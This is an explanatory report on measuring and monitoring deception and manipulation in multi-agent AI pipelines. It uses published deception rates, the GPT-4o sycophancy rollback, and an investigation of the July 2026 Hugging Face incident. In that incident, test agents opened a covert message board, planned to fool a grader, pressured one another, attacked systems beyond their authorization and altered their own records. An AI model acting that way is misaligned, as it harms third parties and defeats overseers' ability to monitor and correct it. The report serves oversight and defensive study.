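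The newer model's advantage was also larger in these two tests (factors of 5.5 and 9.7) than in the representative conversations (2.3). Training may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with disabled tools and missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

Ordinary mistakes were more common than flagged deception. In a chart that accompanies the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8 per cent of gpt-5-thinking responses and 22.0 per cent of o3 responses had at least one major factual error. Another language model, with web access, identified the errors. People who checked the same claims agreed with it 75 per cent of the time, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, the model tended to have found real errors that the people had missed. A monitor that looks for false statements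 in a pipeline will probably find mostly mistakes rather than deception.

### The nearest measurements from 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 repeats the deception measurement on representative ChatGPT prompts. GPT-5.5 had higher rates than GPT-5.4 Thinking in some categories and lower rates in others. It seemed to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, which may have affected the two models differently.

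OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.4 Thinking's rates differed between its original production responses and new responses it generated for the same kind of prompts. Neither the model nor the mix of prompts had changed, so the measurement method must have caused the difference. An operator who compares last month's live rate with a new model's rate on stored prompts could mistake this effect for a change in behaviour. Running both models on the stored prompts is safer.

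The same card covers OpenAI's internal coding agents, which are closer to pipeline workers than a chatbot is. OpenAI took recorded sessions, cut them off at a fixed point, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continue from there. A simulator supplied tool results so that the agents could not affect real systems. The simulated sessions were fairly convincing, since a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose correctly only 52.5 per cent of the time. A monitor then graded each final turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

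Both models reached level 3 in 0.01 per cent of cases, and neither reached level 4. GPT-5.5 did show more of some milder habits, such as acting as though existing work was its own, which resembles the quote worker's exaggeration. The level 3 figure includes false alarms, so the monitor's false-positive rate at that level cannot be much above 0.01 per cent. That is close to what the purchasing assistant would need for half of its alerts to be real, because the earlier calculations also assumed a manipulation rate of 0.01 per cent.

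OpenAI's monitor caught 97.6 per cent of level-3 behaviour in 21 real transcripts that people had labelled, and 69 per cent in 63 borderline ones. OpenAI then tested how the monitor would handle unfamiliar behaviour by deleting the description of each known category from its instructions and having it grade that category's examples again. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the level-3 cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3.

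Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4, so they would see fewer than half of such cases. The company says it is developing further stages to pass unusual lower-graded cases to people. Emergent manipulation between models would be unfamiliar to most monitors, so an operator should either describe it explicitly to the monitor or have people read some of the lower-graded runs.

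### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The largest published study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined how an AI model affects its users. It analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values.

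A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance to the question, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. The most common severe rating, for potential for false beliefs, applied to 0.076 per cent of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In such cases, Claude rarely invented information and more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed, for example by confirming that the user was the target of a conspiracy.

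In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. This is closer to manipulation, because the conversation seems to have affected the user, but many of these users had sought the agreement they received. The figure is probably too low, because a user who acts on a false belief without mentioning it to Claude leaves no evidence in the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues checked the model's grades against 350 labels from one person, covering 50 conversations on seven scales. The grades matched 74 per cent of the time and were within one grade of each other 96 per cent of the time. That is good enough to compare topics, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about a rare top grade. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, and a rate of 0.076 per cent implies that about 1,140 of them were severe. If the model had graded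 5 per cent of the moderate cases one step too high, about 300 of the 1,140 severe grades would be wrong.

In a check on 5,000 other conversations, the screening model also discarded 12 per cent of those that the full grading would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Both checks used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These conversations are not typical. The screening model discarded 78 per cent of them but 93 per cent of the main sample, so its error rate may also differ. Anthropic had validated an earlier study in a similar way, using conversations that users chose to share.

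Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was less than 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Most purchasing runs would look more like the software conversations. An operator who copied the method unchanged might measure almost nothing, because the first step is meant to remove purely technical use of tools.

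Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics could not explain all of the increase. The researchers could not tell whether the model or its users had changed, because the increase came around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but was gradual, and different kinds of people may have begun to leave ratings.

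### What each rate could be compared with

| Measurement | Sample | Rate | Check on the classifier | Possible baseline for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI) | Conversations representative of ChatGPT use | 2.1% of responses | 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal set | One model's false reports about its own work |
| Major factual errors, gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI) | Prompts representative of ChatGPT use | 4.8% of responses | 75% agreement with people on claims | Ordinary mistakes |
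| Level-3 misbehaviour, GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Replayed internal coding sessions | 0.01% of final turns | 97.6% recall on 21 transcripts | Serious misbehaviour by one agent |
| Severe potential for false beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations | 0.076% of conversations | 74% exact agreement with one person | Misleading messages to users |

No one appears to have published a rate for manipulation between models in a live pipeline. These measurements all assess what a single model did, and none tests whether that changed another model's decision. The deception rate comes closest to measuring a worker misleading its orchestrator, because the false reports are similar. But an orchestrator differs from a ChatGPT user, and a worker that has learned from an orchestrator's approval may behave differently. An operator should treat 2.1 per cent as a rough indication of scale,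 not as a baseline for its own system.

The rate of deception also depends on whether it is measured per model call or per run. At 2.1 per cent per call, about 14 per cent of purchasing runs would contain a deceptive message if the calls were independent. The choice of unit can also affect comparisons between models. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often because it made more claims in each response.

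Some test sets with "production" in their name can't serve as baselines. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, its "Production Benchmarks" consist of deliberately difficult cases, and error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after the release.

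The evidence before the release was mixed. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and a small number of users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compared the new version with the old. Some experts who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at OpenAI were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

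User approval also influenced the training, because the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but combining them may have caused the problem. The company's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

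Ratings were therefore part of both the training and the A/B test, so the test was a poor check on the training. A model that learns to win approval will tend to score well on a measure of approval, whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering. The purchasing operator could make the same mistake by rewarding the pipeline whenever the office manager confirms an order, and then judging the pipeline by its confirmation rate. Leaving out the 30 per cent return charge would probably increase both the reward and the confirmation rate.

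Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Claude data. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values. Users often expressed regret in those conversations, so ratings seem to reflect a harm only after the user has noticed it.

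Two days after the release, feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began a full reversal, which took about 24 hours. It also announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testing by hand, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Most importantly, behaviour problems can now block a release even when the A/B results are good.

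By August, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly. The GPT-5 card reports that in early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. The score on fixed prompts had fallen by 64 per cent, so the two measures agreed fairly well. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the live measurement relied on a similar score, it would miss any flattery that score overlooks.

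The GPT-4o update involved one model influencing people, not one model manipulating another. But an orchestrator's acceptance rate has the same weakness as the users' ratings. It may rise because a worker has fooled the orchestrator.

### Three faults at once

The second failure involved no manipulation at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025. The causes were faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

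| Began | Fault | Models affected | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| 25 August | A wrong setting made unlikely words probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| 25 or 26 August | A change in how Claude picks its next word exposed a bug that could discard the most probable one | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

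The first fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic's evaluations didn't reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose Claude normally completes 90 per cent of tasks and the fault cut this to 60 per cent on the affected requests. The overall rate would have dropped by only 0.24 percentage points. By the standard used earlier, detecting that drop would take about 250,000 test tasks from before the fault and as many from after it. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On the same assumptions, the overall rate would have dropped by 4.8 points, and about 740 tasks from each period would have been enough to detect it.

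Those calculations assume that the test tasks pass through the same faulty routing as customers' requests. A test that always reaches a correctly configured server will never detect this fault, however many tasks it includes. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

The overlap made the causes hard to separate, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints spiked that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change. Routing was also "sticky", so someone whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some customers got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.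 When several faults contribute to one count of complaints, fixing one may barely reduce the count, so the fix can appear to have failed.

Anthropic's public notices show that the causes emerged slowly. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a notice that listed two separate problems affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, after an earlier report about Opus 4 and 4.1. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

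The third fault would have been particularly troublesome for a replay test. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could also change with unrelated operations before or after it, or when engineers turned on debugging tools. An older workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024. Engineers triggered the failure when they removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause, and the change looked like a repair in the log.

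Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the failed requests they needed to reproduce the faults. Sharma and colleagues used a model to grade conversations and showed researchers only summaries. This method can estimate a rate while protecting privacy, but it is less useful for finding a bug, which may depend on the exact input. Operators also face legal limits on what they may read. Storing technical details, such as the server, route and model version, separately from the messages would partly solve the problem, because engineers could see whether the complaints cluster on one type of server without opening a conversation.

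Anthropic also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, added tests for unexpected characters, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising privacy. It asked users to keep sending those reports, which had been the first sign of trouble, though a slow one. The first reports, in early August, were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints, and their number and persistence didn't lead to an investigation until late August.

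Complaints at least moved in the right direction here, because people dislike broken answers. A misled orchestrator has no reason to report a problem, and the office manager will complain only after discovering, for example, that Imber was never asked for a quote. A low complaint rate is therefore much better evidence that a pipeline works than that its models are honest with one another.

### When reasoning becomes harder to monitor

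In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Comparing rates between model versions is therefore risky when the monitor depends on the chain of thought.

If 2.5 per cent of a model's responses are deceptive and the monitor catches 84 per cent of them, it will flag 2.1 per cent of all responses, ignoring false alarms. Suppose the next version is just as deceptive, but its reasoning reveals less, so the monitor catches only half of the deceptive responses. The flagged share will then fall to 1.25 per cent, which would look like a large improvement in honesty on a dashboard.

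The comparison between o3 and gpt-5-thinking may have the opposite error. In a section added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's reasoning is easier to monitor than o3's, averaged over a set of tests. If this was also true of deception in ChatGPT conversations, the monitor caught a larger share of it in the newer model, and deception fell more steeply than the published rates did.

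Reasoning can also become less informative in one kind of task while remaining easy to monitor overall. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 about as easy to monitor as other models in its series, except on two sets of health questions. In one set, the model expressed caution about a patient's own diagnosis in its reasoning and did not cite it as evidence, but the diagnosis still made the model more likely to choose that answer. The monitor reasonably but wrongly classified the diagnosis as unused.

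An operator who changes models should therefore remeasure how much the monitor catches, testing both models on the same planted cases, which should include the kinds of task the pipeline performs. The operator should also track at least one signal that doesn't rely on reasoning text, such as how often reports contradict tool records. That rate can be compared across models if the logs are equally complete.

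## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: what the agents' messages showed afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was a security evaluation, not a commercial pipeline, and OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure how well they could attack software. OpenAI intended every agent to work in isolation, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. Because OpenAI had kept these messages and the agents' written reasoning, outside investigators could later see how the agents had influenced one another.

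Unlike the agents in this evaluation, the purchasing assistant's models have an orchestrator and permitted routes, and nobody asks them to break into anything. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents also ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. The incident therefore can't show how often such behaviour occurs in commercial services. But like the quote worker when a supplier's site is down, the agents expected an automatic check to decide whether they had succeeded, and many had no honest way to pass it. They could also reach one another through a shared tool, and most of the evidence was on the operator's own machines during the attack.

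### From isolated agents to a shared message board

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the isolation failed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI. From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which all fetched software packages from the same internal store. Some noticed other agents' activity there, and on 8 July they began leaving each other notes. The main message board started that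 evening, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings. They held off using them because they believed that a model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its string improperly, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed straight away.

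On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the agent got data out of one of the company's servers, and hundreds of others abandoned their projects to join the attack. About 700 agents took part, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Many of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine.

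### Orders, pressure and vetoes

The agent that started the board handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer called itself PHASEONE[big] ("[big]" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI redacted) and began to assign work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its influence probably reached further, because the recipients often delegated parts of the work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to it. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15 to 50 per cent.

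PHASEONE[big] also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own runs but would give the others useful information. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. Another told it that its run had already lost its value and that the result would help hundreds, and added "please honor commit". The reluctant agent reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but it decided to keep the promise. Wijk and colleagues did not establish whether it went through with the experiment.

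The appeal to the promise counts as pressure under the working rule, because a commitment to another agent had nothing to do with the task OpenAI had set. The claim that the run had lost its value is harder to classify, because it was false but the sender seems to have believed it. The check that supposedly made the run worthless didn't exist. A monitor that compares messages with the sender's input would probably treat the claim as an honest mistake, even though it may have led the recipient to lose a run that could have passed.

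Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it.

These cases show what agents read and did next, but not how much the messages affected their actions. An analysis model tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 with interest in the scorer, 25 with an assignment or division of labour, and 21 with helping peers. This suggests that news of a discovery drew in more agents than orders did, although Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags closely. Agents running on the same model can also reach the same idea separately. Two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other.

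A replay test could have measured the influence of a particular message. But OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident, so neither the investigators nor its own researchers could run it. An operator who withdraws a misbehaving model for safety should therefore keep a secure way to replay its decisions.

### Contact and traffic

The first signal was unexpected contact between agents. The design allowed no messages between them, so a single message could justify an alarm and OpenAI did not need to estimate a normal rate. Its records contain a note from one agent to others dated 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board for such notes. Security staff came across the practice again on 27 June.

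OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages. A new message appeared on 8 July, about 19 hours after the first agents in the investigators' data started. The agents then communicated for two and a half days before they got any data out of Hugging Face. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anybody was reading the messages during that time.

A monitor that draws a graph of contacts, as SentinelAgent does, could also have missed them. Every agent had permission to use the package store, so each link from an agent to the store looked legitimate. The forbidden path ran from one agent through the store to another, and to find it a monitor has to match what one agent writes with what another reads. The same problem would arise in the purchasing assistant if workers left each other instructions in a shared file of supplier notes.

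The volume of traffic was also visible early, but OpenAI noticed it only when the store stopped working on 4 July. The part of the rebuilt store that held the main board eventually contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million belonged to the board. On a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that less than 5 per cent of the other 18.8 million came from ordinary use. On that estimate, improper entries outnumbered ordinary ones by more than 20 to one.

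A chart of new entries per agent would probably have shown this, provided its baseline period came before the misuse began. A chart of total entries would have been harder to interpret, because launching tens of thousands of agents raises the total even without misuse.

### Coordination and wording

The share of assignments sent by a single agent would have been a misleading signal. PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 20 per cent of assignments on 9 July but only about 5 per cent by 11 July, when it was less active and other coordinators had taken over much of the work. An operator watching for a single agent gaining control would have thought the situation was improving as the attack grew. The percentages are uncertain because they depend on comparing two different ways of classifying messages.

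In the purchasing assistant, the orchestrator is supposed to send every assignment, so a high concentration among senders would be normal. An assignment from any other model would be worth investigating. Tracing which model passed work to which would be more informative than counting messages, as the nine agents out of 30 show.

The wording of some messages showed pressure from 9 July, when one agent urged another to volunteer for a test that might end its run. The volunteer's transcript stops right after the test. Wijk and colleagues don't report how many messages applied pressure, but they sorted the board's messages by type. Between 7 and 13 July, about 37,400 shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked a question or made a request, and 3,800 dealt with coordination.

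Searching for a list of urgent words would have worked poorly on this traffic. Agents routinely labelled alerts as urgent, and they wrote most messages in strings of abbreviations that even the investigators found hard to interpret without context. About 87 per cent of the entries were encoded pieces of files, which had no wording to analyse until someone reassembled them. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified and inspected far fewer.

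The post that did most to start the attack was also an announcement rather than a demand. One agent reported that a way into Hugging Face's data worked, another confirmed it, and participation rose within hours. This is consistent with Check Point's experiment, in which agents followed their peers' example more readily than their peers' arguments.

### When nearly everyone changed course

The most dramatic signal came on 11 July, when agents suddenly switched to the same activity. After the first data left Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC, the share of agents on the board that took part rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined, though some may have done so only briefly.

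The attack had begun by the time this change was obvious, but detecting it could still have been useful. The busiest hour for joining was from about 08:00 to 09:00. An alarm at 09:00 would have come more than four hours after the first data left, but seven hours before the attack escalated at 16:07, when the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The records also show how a monitor could raise a false alarm. Many agents stopped at once on 12 July, most likely because an outside process ended their runs. The sudden drop in traffic could have been mistaken for an improvement in behaviour. A monitor that looks for changes shared by many agents therefore needs a log of when the operator starts and stops batches of agents, just as it needs a log of rule changes.

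### Reasoning that hid very little

The agents' reasoning contained the clearest evidence. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Such doubts rarely limited what the agents did, although at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

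OpenAI had long monitored its models' reasoning, but mainly where its staff used them for coding, not in research runs like these. The company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI knew by then what to look for, and it doesn't say how often the same monitor would have alerted staff to harmless runs. Checking OpenAI's past claims was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

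The agents may also have been unusually candid. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. One agent supposed that its thoughts might not be logged. The investigators suggest that the agents may have been unconcerned about who reads their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train models on it. A model that has learned to expect its reasoning to be read might write less or write something different.

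Complaints from agents were informative in the DeepMind run, but they would not have helped here. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting the problem wasn't their task, while others saw no way to report it and didn't look for one. An operator who wants such warnings should at least give every agent an obvious way to report problems and have someone read the reports.

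### What finally raised the alarm

People at OpenAI had seen several warnings before the attack, but they learned of their agents' role only after Hugging Face had detected it independently:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
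| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | It shut the agents out and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the disclosure | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that day |
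| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face and recognised the connection |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", largely using its own AI. The disclosure appeared on a Thursday, so the detection probably came no earlier than Monday 13 July, two days after the first data left. In the company's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the last recorded action is at 14:14 UTC that Monday.

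OpenAI's alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was for a separate attack on its own systems. It came more than eight days after the first data left Hugging Face and nearly eleven days after the new messages began. OpenAI connected the two attacks only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Willison (2026) singles out this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. None of the signals in the agents' messages led to the discovery.

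The earlier alerts suggest better detection alone would not have been enough. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders already knew about the message board and knew that agents were using the store to reach other parts of the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response, and says its incident leaders did not grasp in early July that the board existed or why the communication mattered.

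OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule is practical only if false alerts are rare. At 1,000 false alerts a day, as in the first purchasing example, staff would have to resolve one every minute and a half.

### What a baseline would have flagged

Unexpected contact is the only signal that didn't take hindsight to identify. Isolated agents should not have exchanged any messages, and OpenAI could have written that rule before it launched the first agent.

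OpenAI went back through the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication was roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A chart of how often agents made contact might not have shown this change, but grading each contact by severity would have. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels, which supports the idea that models can learn to influence one another simply because training rewards it.

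Wijk and colleagues charted messages about Hugging Face after they knew it was the target, and their chart clearly shows the agents' shared change on 11 July. A monitor running that day would have needed a measure that didn't depend on knowing the topic in advance, such as how closely the agents' actions resembled those of the previous day. But the board was less than three days old, and its main subject had already shifted from solving the tasks to fooling the scorer, so there was little normal behaviour to use for comparison.

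The published findings can't be used to calculate false-positive rates either, because Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board. Misbehaviour was also much more common here than in the purchasing example. Suppose that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents (it has not released the exact number). The 1,200 on the board would be 6 per cent of them. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of those 1,200 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would have a precision of 85 per cent. The same monitor had a precision of 0.9 per cent in the purchasing example, where one run in 10,000 was manipulative. Detecting an event on this scale would therefore be weak evidence that a monitor could find a few manipulative runs.

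### What it took to read the records

Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. A purchasing run is far shorter and should cost far less to examine, but an investigation may have to cover many more runs.

Collecting the right transcripts was difficult too. The first 285 or so came from searches for signs of intrusion, and OpenAI later estimated that they contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators then received the transcripts of nearly all agents that had interacted with the main board, whether or not the transcripts looked suspicious. To check this larger set, an analysis model tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. For 93 messages, it found the exact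 action that produced each one, and for six more it found the likely author. An operator who keeps or reviews only suspicious runs could miss most of an incident.

Wijk and colleagues believe they had records of a little over 90 per cent of what these agents did on the board. Resets of the agents' working environments had erased some of the rest, and some transcripts ended early. The records lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. The order of events is therefore more reliable over hours than over minutes.

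Wijk and colleagues had more material than people could have read in six days, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that other errors remain, and they think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the ones they found.

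The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second thought the first might even have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the attacker's actions. A monitor that treats approval from an agent's peers as legitimate authorization could excuse almost anything a group of agents agrees to do.

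GPT-5.6 Sol was a risky choice of investigator for another reason, since about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case in which it lied about the transcripts, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They could have reduced this risk by having a model from another company repeat part of the analysis. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help reconstruct about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

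OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, ruled out questions about its own response, and could redact confidential details. The investigators took no payment and say that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgements about the draft, but they stand by its findings. The evidence on what first raised the alarm, and how long that took, comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

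### Records that agents can change

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no sign of a larger deception. But 7 per cent is a minimum, because skilful alterations would be harder to detect.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. However, Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither account explains the difference.

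This makes comparing reports with tool records less useful to an operator. If the quote worker can change the record of its own calls, a match between that record and its report proves very little. The operator should take the record from a system the worker can't reach, such as the gateway that passes requests to suppliers. Hugging Face did something similar when it compared the attackers' logs with those of its own platform. Agreement between records that different parties control is much stronger evidence than a complete trace from one source.

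The operator also needs a reliable record of who sent each message. Anyone on the agents' board could post under any name, and one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages back to the transcripts to confirm that the same agent usually posted under a given name. In a pipeline, the software that delivers a message should record the sender, so nobody has to rely on the name in the text.

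A gap in a record can result from a memory reset rather than tampering. Two of the 100 messages in the tracing test came from an agent whose memory had reverted to an earlier state after a reset. When it later saw those messages on the board, it noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

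## What operators can record, review and pay for

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept its agents' messages and reasoning. An operator who uses standard tracing software with its default settings will probably keep neither.

### What a standard trace contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names and formats for software records. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Two of its documents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, list the fields for language models. Applied to the quote worker in the chair order, they give this:

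| Question | Fields | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Which worker acted, and in which version? | Agent identifier, name, version | Yes, if the application supplies them |
| Which model answered? | Model requested, model that responded | Yes |
| How much did it read and write? | Input and output tokens | Yes |
| Which tools did it use, and did any call fail? | Tool name, call identifier, type of error | Yes |
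| Which supplier did it ask, and what came back? | Tool arguments and results | No |
| What did it read, and what did it report? | Instructions, input messages, output messages | No |

The default trace would therefore show that the quote worker made two tool calls and that one timed out. It would not show which suppliers the worker contacted, or that the worker claimed to have checked all three. A monitor could count the calls but not compare them with the worker's report. The operator also couldn't run a replay test, which needs the worker's exact instructions and messages.

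By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the text of prompts and answers because it is often sensitive and bulky. For live services where either is a concern, it recommends storing the text in a separate system with its own access rules and keeping only a reference in the trace. The default is easy to overlook. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, one line of code starts tracing calls to OpenAI's models, but the developer has to turn on the recording of prompts and answers separately.

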